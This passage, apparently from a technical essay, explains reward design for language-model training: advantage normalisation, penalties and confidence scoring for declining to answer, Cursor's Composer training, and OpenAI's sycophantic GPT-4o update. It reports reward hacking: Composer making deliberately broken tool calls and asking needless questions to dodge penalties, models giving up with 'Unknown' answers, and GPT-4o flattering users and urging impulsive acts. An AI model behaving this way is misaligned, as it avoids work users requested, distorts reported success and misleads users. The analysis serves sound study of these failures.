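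Without division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. The scale of the rewards may explain this, since correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. For example, if two answers in a group score 3 for correctness and two score −3, subtracting the mean gives advantages of ±3. If the answers in another group differ only in format, with two scoring 1 and two scoring 0, the advantages are ±0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages ±1 in both groups, so format counts for six times as much relative to correctness.

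Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with a reward for correctness, several rewards for behaviour and style, and a length penalty. The team considers it "crucial" to minimise the bias that comes from transforming advantages, and leaving out the division is one way it does so. The team warns that with the division, "small behavioral differences get massively upweighted" when all the answers in a group are equally correct. The report gives no results from training the model with the division, so it does not show how much leaving it out improved accuracy or quality.

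The two positions are compatible. In groups of equally correct answers, the division amplifies any remaining difference. Liu and colleagues' model needed to learn that difference, because a tool call in the wrong format may be useless. Cursor did not want a slight difference in style or length to count as much as a difference in correctness.

Other comparisons also give mixed results:

| Work | Setting | Result without the division |
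|---|---|---|
| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) | Open-ended tasks with finely graded rewards | Faster learning and a higher peak reward |
| *Part I* (2025) | Mathematical reasoning | More stable when rewards were tightly bunched, little difference when they were spread out |
| *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) | Countdown, a number puzzle | Average accuracy of 85% instead of 60% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but 84% instead of 86% for a 3-billion one |

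Without the division, the size of the updates depends on the scale of the rewards. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) warns that a large scale can make training unstable and a small one can make it slow. Its method divides by a standard deviation over the whole batch. Advantages in a group of nearly identical rewards then stay small, because other groups determine most of the divisor.

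*ExpThink* (2026) divides by the number of correct answers instead of the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 answers to an easy question are correct, and half of them lose 0.1 for length. GRPO gives advantages of ±1, while ExpThink gives about ±0.003. If only two of 16 answers to a hard question are correct, and one of them loses 0.1, the two correct answers get about +0.44 and +0.39. The model therefore learns mainly to be correct on hard questions, and length is the main signal only on easy ones, where the updates are small.

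## Rewards for stating confidence and for declining to answer

A model that scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gains nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Designers can penalise wrong answers so that declining sometimes scores best, or they can ask the model how confident it is and score that too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that the answer most likely to be correct still has the highest expected reward under one way of scoring confidence. The proof no longer holds if the weight on the confidence score is doubled.

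### Charging for wrong answers

In three-way scoring, a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p − L(1 − p) on average. As with the crash penalty for self-driving cars, this gives a threshold. Answering beats declining when

p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 1 the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with L = 3 if it is more than 75% likely. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) suggests L = 1 for homework help and L = 100, a threshold of 99%, for medical diagnosis.

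Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the field mostly sets L to 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Developers who want a high score on such tests end up with models that present guesses as confident answers.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter account of the same argument, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns show those results under three-way scoring, in points per 100 questions.

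| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scores higher when errors carry no penalty, but gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher for any penalty L above about 0.04. At L = 1, even gpt-5-thinking-mini guesses too often. Only 46% of its answers are correct, so it would have scored higher by declining every question.

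Kalai and colleagues want each benchmark question to include the threshold t and the penalty for a mistake, t/(1 − t). (The penalty is 3 for t = 0.75, although the paper gives 2.) One model can be best under every penalty if it can read the threshold, whereas if the threshold is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one may each be best under a different penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of the argument in *Nature* in May 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

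Models told to answer only above a given confidence do not necessarily follow that threshold closely. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B tended to decline when its confidence was below about 39% if it had been given no threshold. When the instructions did state one, the model gave its own confidence too little weight, so that a rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

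### Training with three-way scoring

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used three-way scoring with L = 1 as the reward in GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. The table shows how the model handled the test questions, in percent.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
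| Declining scored as wrong | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-way scoring | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The two-way reward almost eliminated declining to answer. The model trained with three-way scoring gave 3.7 percentage points fewer correct answers than the two-way model, but 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. The gain in accuracy over the untrained model seems to depend on the documents. Without them, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, but correct answers also fell, from 40.1% to 38.7%.

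In a GRPO group of two responses, one wrong and one "I don't know", two-way scoring gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Three-way scoring gives the wrong answer an advantage of −1 and "I don't know" an advantage of +1. These advantages are the same for any L above 0, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels L, as it cancelled the weight on length in the previous section. The size of L matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer.

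Wei and colleagues also tried adding a reward or penalty for declining to answer. If the reward for declining is a, and the average reward for answering is still 2p − 1, the threshold for answering moves to p = (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

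The model changed as predicted each time. Wei and colleagues prefer the middle row because it has the highest share of right answers minus wrong ones. That measure is also the reward used in the middle row, so it is not an independent reason to prefer that row. If half a point is added for each declined question, the bottom row scores highest, 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward for declining depends on how much a wrong answer harms the people who use the model.

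### Scoring the stated confidence

Three-way scoring tells the user only which side of one threshold the model thinks it is on. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and used the reward

R = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The squared gap is the Brier penalty, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

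It looks as though a model could cheat here, by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and truthfully stating a confidence of 0. The algebra shows that this doesn't pay. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The choice of q affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when q = p, so honest confidence is best. The answer then earns

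p − p(1 − p) = p²

on average. Since p² rises with p, the likeliest answer still wins. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, while the deliberate mistake earns 0.

The same reward can be built from three-way scoring, which helps explain why it works. Suppose an examiner draws the threshold t at random, favouring low values (with density 2(1 − t)), deducts t/(1 − t) for a mistake, and counts the model as declining whenever q is below t. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² on average and a wrong one loses q², exactly as under R. A doubtful answer counts as declined under most thresholds, so an attempt with honestly stated confidence loses nothing on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that other ways of weighting the thresholds are also safe.

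Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers grouped into ten bands by confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
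|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The loss of accuracy on HotpotQA is 9 questions in 1,000. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with accuracy of 72.7% instead of 72.9% and calibration error of 0.10 instead of 0.26.

A model could get a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy every time, so that measure is not enough by itself. But given one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer, the model trained with the penalty was more confident in the right one 69% of the time, compared with about half the time for the model trained on correctness alone. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained to judge that model's answers, came fairly close to the penalty-trained model's calibration error (0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere), but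 this approach requires running two models.

They also tried rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a mistake, which is three-way scoring with L = 1 on a different scale. Accuracy was again 62.1%, but the model had learned about only one threshold, and its calibration error was 0.31 when they made it answer every question and state its confidence. Damani and colleagues add that a model that learns to decline hard questions may stop attempting them, and so never improve at them.

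### When giving up scores higher

If the Brier penalty is given a weight w, stating honest confidence is still best, but an answer with probability p of being right now earns p − wp(1 − p) on average. At w = 2, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.

A logarithmic penalty has the same fault. It adds log q to the reward if the answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. The model still earns the most on average by reporting its confidence honestly, but an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

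| Chance of being right | Brier, w = 1 | Brier, w = 2 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

For any w above 1, giving up scores higher on average than an honest attempt when p is below 1 − 1/w, so w = 1 is the largest safe weight. The logarithmic penalty has no safe weight, because at any weight the average penalty exceeds the expected reward for being right when p is small enough. Designers can make this range of p very small by lowering the weight. At a weight of about 0.19, one of the settings that Tan and colleagues tested, giving up scores higher only when p is below about 1.3%.

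Damani and colleagues found that the logarithmic penalty failed in a toy task where the model had to predict the next draw from a five-way lottery after seeing at most five draws. The model learned to give the invalid answer −1 with zero confidence nearly every time, and its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was 34.4%. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of this behaviour.

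Tan and colleagues then looked for the problem in ordinary datasets. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training, in percent.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1 | 62.7 | 21.0 | 32.3 |
| Brier, w = 1 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 20.3 | 31.2 |
| Brier, w = 2 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 | 31.9 |
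| Logarithmic, weight 1 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 |

By the end of training, a model might give up on a question by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On the modified HotpotQA questions, it gave up mostly on the hard ones, as the formula predicts. The formula was less accurate elsewhere. At w = 2, the model kept trying on hard BigMath problems, although it got only a third of them right and would have earned a higher reward by giving up. On DeepMath, it gave up on every question, including some it could probably have answered. Tan and colleagues leave open what causes these different outcomes.

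### A reliable grader and a model that finds the optimum

In the proof, p is the probability that the grader marks the answer right. If the grader fails to recognise one correct answer in ten, a model that is certain of its answer gets the highest expected reward by stating 90% confidence. An unreliable grader can also change which answer has the highest expected reward. Suppose one answer is 60% likely to be true, but the grader accepts its wording only 80% of the time when it is true. Another is 50% likely to be true and is always accepted when it is true. The second is more likely to be marked right, at 50% against 48%. Damani and colleagues found enough grading noise in mathematics datasets to destabilise training, so they kept only problems with numerical answers.

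The proof also identifies the best policy but doesn't show that training will reach it. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search a copy of Wikipedia before they answer. They compared the safe weight of 1 with a weight of 1/3, and with a reward that gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0. The table shows percentage accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

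| Model | Correctness only | Brier, w = 1 | Brier, w = 1/3 | Fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1 | 22.3 | 44.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7 | 28.5 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1 | 65.2 | 67.7 | 69.3 |

The largest model did well here, but on another test, SimpleQA-verified, the weight of 1 cut its accuracy from 40.7% to 24.4%.

Overconfidence at the start of training may be part of the reason. At w = 1, an answer with stated confidence q earns p² − (q − p)² on average, which is negative whenever q is more than twice p. Before training, the smallest agent was right 34% of the time and averaged 90% confidence on a sample of its mistakes. If it stated 90% throughout, trying would earn about −0.19 and giving up would earn 0. Learning to state 34% would earn more than giving up, but giving up may be easier to learn. At w = 1/3, the same overconfident attempt earns about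 +0.16, so the reward favours trying even before the agent's stated confidence becomes more accurate. Overconfidence can't be the full explanation, because Damani and colleagues' model also started out far too confident and kept its accuracy.

Xuan and colleagues call the loss of accuracy reward hacking. Giving up did raise the reward above its starting level, but it was not the best policy available. The average reward at w = 1 is accuracy minus the average Brier penalty, and they report both for three models on three tests. In seven of the nine comparisons, the model trained with the fixed margin would have scored higher under the w = 1 reward than the model trained on that reward. The smaller weight and the margin both give worse calibration than w = 1. For the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, calibration error was about 0.30 with either, compared with 0.09 at w = 1 and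 0.53 with correctness alone.

Training can also fail to teach honest confidence because the model never states it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that GRPO learns only from the confidence values that the model states. If every response states 90%, training cannot reinforce a response that states 30%.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) computes one advantage for the reasoning, based on correctness, and another for the stated confidence. This removes the gain from giving a wrong answer on purpose. But its confidence reward uses the absolute gap between the stated confidence and the outcome instead of the squared gap, and the absolute gap does not reward honesty. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, stating 100% leaves an average gap of 0.30 and stating 70% leaves 0.42. The paper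 therefore shifts the target from the single outcome towards the accuracy of the whole group of responses. With an equal mix of the two, the best confidence to state for that answer would still be 85% rather than 70%.

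## A coding agent that avoided its penalties: Cursor's Composer

Three-way scoring gives "I don't know" a score of 0 on purpose. In 2026 Cursor described two cases in which its coding model, Composer, could avoid a penalty by not doing the task, although nobody had intended to allow that. Composer works inside Cursor's programming assistant, where it reads a user's code, edits files and runs commands. (Cursor announced in August that SpaceX had acquired the company, and the assistant has since become Grok Build, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

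### Training on users' reactions

Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on live use by putting a version of the model into its product, recording how people respond to the model's work, and turning those responses into rewards.

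Each cycle draws on billions of tokens from interactions. After the update, Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. Cursor releases the version if the tests show no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

The speed helps because this kind of training works best on responses from the current version of the model. Jackson and colleagues say older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy and training needs large batches.

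They then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, and report that live training improved Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor does not report how many users took part, how uncertain the figures are, or whether the changes are relative or absolute. It also does not publish the reward formula, so the first two measures may be part of what the model was trained to improve.

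### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a terminal command, and some of its calls are invalid. At first, Cursor discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never received a negative reward.

Suppose success earns +1 and failure earns −1. An attempt with probability p of success then earns 2p − 1 on average, as in three-way scoring with a penalty of 1. A discarded example adds nothing to the update, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 if training uses the rewards as they stand. A broken call therefore scores higher than a real attempt whenever p is below one half. At a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average.

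Training excludes the discarded examples, so it can't directly reinforce broken calls. But it makes valid calls less likely on tasks where they usually fail, which shifts probability to the model's other possible outputs, including broken calls.

If training subtracts a baseline, discarding an example is the same as scoring it at the baseline. With a baseline of 0.4, the average over all requests, the model would do better to make a broken call than a valid attempt whenever its chance of success was below 70%. If the baseline were instead the average of several valid attempts at the same task, this incentive would disappear, because those attempts would have an average advantage of 0. That average is hard to get in live use, where a request normally gets one response. Cursor does not say which baseline it uses.

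Avoiding the penalty this way also makes the recorded success rate look better. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A model that attempts every task completes 55% of them and gets an average reward of 0.1. A model that makes a broken call on every hard task completes only 45% but gets an average reward of 0.4, and the success rate among the remaining examples is 90%.

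Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, a real attempt with any chance of success scores higher on average. Cursor does not say whether the negative reward applies to the call alone or to the whole response. The difference matters for accidental errors, because if each of 200 calls in a response has a 0.5% chance of being invalid, 63% of such responses will contain at least one broken call.

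### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the share of responses with edits fell steeply.

With rewards of +1 for a good edit and −1 for a bad one, this should have stopped by itself. If a question earns 0, editing scores higher on average whenever the edit is more likely to be good than bad. Jackson and colleagues say the incentive never reversed because of "a particular quirk in our reward function". They do not describe the quirk, but either of two simple faults would have this effect.

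One is a term that can only subtract. If a good edit earns 0 and a bad one earns −1, an edit with probability p of being good earns −(1 − p) on average, which is below 0 unless the model is certain to get it right. Asking a question earns 0, so it scores higher than editing on almost every request.

The other is a moving baseline. Suppose training compares each edit with the average of recent edits and gives a response without an edit an advantage of 0. Suppose also that four kinds of request are equally common, and that their chances of a good edit are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%.

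| Stage | Requests the model edits | Average reward for an edit | Requests where an edit scores below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% | 0.2 | 50%, 30% |
| 2 | 90%, 70% | 0.6 | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.8 | None |

Each time the model stops making its riskiest edits, the average reward of the remaining edits rises, and some that were above average are now below it. The model ends up making edits on only a quarter of requests, although edits on half of them would have earned a positive reward.

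Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but has not published the change. One possible remedy is to reward a question according to the result of the edit that follows it, minus a small penalty for the user's time. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1, and the penalty is 0.1. If a question raises the chance of a good edit from 30% to 90%, the expected reward is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for asking and −0.4 for editing straight away. If the request was already clear enough for a 90% chance, the expected reward for asking is still 0.7, but editing straight away is better at 0.8.

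The measures in the A/B test could fail to show this problem or even improve because of it. In the table above, the share of good edits rises from 60% to 90% as the model abandons the harder requests, and asking a question usually takes less time than making an edit. There is no sign that this explains Composer 1.5's gains, but the published results do not include how often each version made edits.

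### Showing nothing on purpose

A score of 0 for doing nothing is sometimes right. Cursor had already used live training for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next change as they type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a reward meant to make Tab show a suggestion only if the user was at least 25% likely to accept it. In its simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0, which is three-way scoring with a threshold of 25%. The actual reward also accounted for the suggestion's size and possible further suggestions.

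The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of use, and rejected fewer.

Little is lost when Tab makes no suggestion, because the user hasn't asked for one. Composer's users have asked it to do something, so avoiding the task is a failure even if the reward counts it as neutral.

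### Composer 2's extra terms

Cursor's March 2026 report on Composer 2 says the model started from Kimi K2.5 and was trained in simulated coding sessions. Its reward depended on whether its code was correct and concise and followed good engineering practice. Cursor also rewarded coding style and communication, and penalised poor use of tools, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

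The model could avoid the to-do penalty by making no list. If each unfinished item subtracts 0.1 from the reward and the model leaves 20% of items unfinished, a five-item list lowers the reward by 0.1 on average. With a reward of 1 for a completed task, making the list increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of completion by more than ten percentage points. Cursor does not report whether Composer stopped making lists.

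Cursor also watched for new habits during training and occasionally added a reward term to deal with them. At one point the model started leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments. At another it stopped using its other tools and did everything through the terminal.

Other reward terms may have encouraged both habits, though the report does not identify the cause of either. Cursor's length penalty counts reasoning tokens and tool-call tokens with separate weights, so if reasoning carries a higher weight, the model can reduce its penalty by moving reasoning into the comments of a file it is editing. The penalty also counts tool calls, which the model can reduce by using a single terminal command to search, read and edit several files.

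As with Moonshot's orchestrator, training can correct a habit only if the model still sometimes does something else. If every attempt at a task uses only the terminal, a new penalty leaves the advantages unchanged, so designers need to notice a habit early.

They also need to measure the opposite fault. Cursor has a separate test for unwanted editing, in which users ask questions and the model should leave the code alone. A model that never edited would do well on it, so the test could not have revealed the fall in Composer's editing rate. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, code quality and the model's response to interruptions.

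### A length penalty that flattens out

Cursor wanted quick answers to easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones. Its length penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set the curve's shape. The amount of effort, x, is a weighted sum of six quantities: tokens of reasoning, tool calls, tool output and the final message, plus the number of tool calls and the number of turns. Tool output counts even though the model does not write it, so printing a whole file to find one line adds to the penalty. Making several calls at once reduces the number of turns, and Cursor reports that the model learned to do this.

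With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1).

| Effort x | Penalty | Cost of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.10 |

The penalty for an extra unit of effort is about a fifth as large at x = 99 as at x = 3. Cursor reasons that users notice extra effort more on a task that needs a few tool calls than on one that needs hundreds.

The curve also makes it less likely that a short failure outscores a long success. Suppose a completed task scores 1 before the penalty, an immediate failure scores 0, and the penalty has a weight of 0.05. The completed task then scores below the failure only when x exceeds 120. With a linear penalty of the same size at x = 3, this would happen once x exceeded 30. Because Cursor does not divide advantages by their standard deviation, the weight on length still has an effect when every attempt is correct.

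The formula measures only the model's effort, not the task's difficulty, so each further step adds less to the penalty even when the model is wandering on an easy task. Raising effort from 99 to 120 units adds 2 points before weighting, the same as the first 3 units. The main text of the report gives no values for k, q or the weights, and no results without the penalty.

### What users notice

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward formula can contain a fault. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and react when it isn't, so each attempt at reward hacking is in effect a bug report.

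They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is true, but reward hacking is a problem when the reward fails to capture what users want, as in both of their examples. Users could see the broken calls and the unnecessary questions. However, the training program discarded the examples with broken calls, so any complaints about them never reached the reward. They discovered the excess of questions by monitoring the editing rate, not through user feedback in the reward.

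Users also have to notice the fault. A programmer will notice if the model did not make a requested change, but may miss a security hole or an error that appears only with unusual data. Suppose one style of coding causes obvious faults in 10% of edits, and another causes faults in 20% of edits but users notice only a quarter of them. The reward then reflects faults in 10% of edits for the first style and 5% for the second, so training favours the second style even though it causes twice as many faults. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit, too soon for many hidden faults to show.

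Developers can also find reward hacking in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes synthetic tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a codebase. In one task, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found these workarounds with AI monitoring tools. Users might never have reported them, since recovering lost information this way can be useful in real work.

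Live testing is better at catching faults that people can see but designers did not think to test for. However, users encounter each new fault before Cursor can fix it.

### Feedback on a single step

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work. It will also be harder to tell from this feedback which step caused a problem.

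Composer 2.5's training addresses this difficulty with hints about individual steps. In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that does not exist, gets a "Tool not found" error and carries on with hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. Suppose the task succeeds and the run scores 0.95 after losing 0.05 for the mistake, while the average run scores 0.5. Every step gets an advantage of +0.45, so training makes the bad call more likely along with the valid ones.

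To correct the call, Cursor inserts a hint just before it, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint lowers the probability the model gives to the wrong tool and raises that of a valid one. Cursor then, for that turn only, trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint. The method uses KL divergence, as the KL penalty does, but it pulls the model towards its own behaviour with the hint instead of towards an older version of itself.

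The correction changes only the turn in question, so it does not reward earlier steps that avoid the situation. A penalty for unfinished to-do items, however, gives the model an incentive not to make a list. The correction method works only if a person or program finds the faulty step and the hint improves the model's choice.

Cursor used such hints for behaviour ranging from coding style to communication, and also kept the reward for the run as a whole. It reports no results for a model trained without the hints, so their contribution to Composer 2.5 is unknown.

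## Two reward signals that changed ChatGPT's behaviour

Like Cursor, OpenAI has used a reward based on its users' reactions. It added the reward in April 2025 as part of a ChatGPT update that made the model so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update within days. A year later, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for one of its optional personalities.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward

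OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account of an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI rates each response on several reward signals during training. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The signals chosen and their weights shape how the finished model behaves.

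The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, so this example uses invented numbers to show how the user signal could change which reply scores higher. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.4 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.6 higher on the user signal. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the user signal a weight of u, the flattering reply's total score is higher by 0.6u − 0.4, which is positive when u exceeds two thirds. The last column uses the KL formula from the first section, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that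 gives the flattering reply 20% of the time.

| Weight on the user signal | Flattering reply's lead | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 8% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.8 | +0.08 | 36% |
| 1 | +0.20 | 65% |

At a weight of 0.5, the frank reply still scores higher, but flattery is about 18 times as common as it was without the user signal.

A new signal can weaken the main one in another way if training divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. If the user signal varies as much as the main signal and independently of it, adding it makes the standard deviation of the total reward about 1.41 times that of the main signal alone. A one-point difference on the main signal then changes the advantage 71% as much as before. OpenAI does not say whether it rescales rewards this way.

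### Other possible causes

The update also changed ChatGPT's memory, which carries information over from earlier conversations, and added fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own but may have contributed to sycophancy in combination. Simple addition can produce this effect. If a flattering reply starts 0.4 behind another reply and three changes close the gap by 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, the three together put it ahead by 0.05, but no single change puts it ahead, so testing each one separately would miss the problem.

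OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. More recent experiments make it plausible that memory contributed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invited them to agree with doubtful claims (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic, so the experiment does not show how much ChatGPT's real memory added to its sycophancy.

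Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked whether people generally prefer agreeable answers. In three datasets of human comparisons between responses, people chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

The difference depended on the source of the ratings, however. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings probably resemble the Chatbot Arena votes more closely, because they also come from users judging answers to their own questions.

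### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on that measure even if its advice has become worse.

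Accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said users preferred a candidate called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

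The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. It did not say in either account that it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

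### Experiments with user feedback

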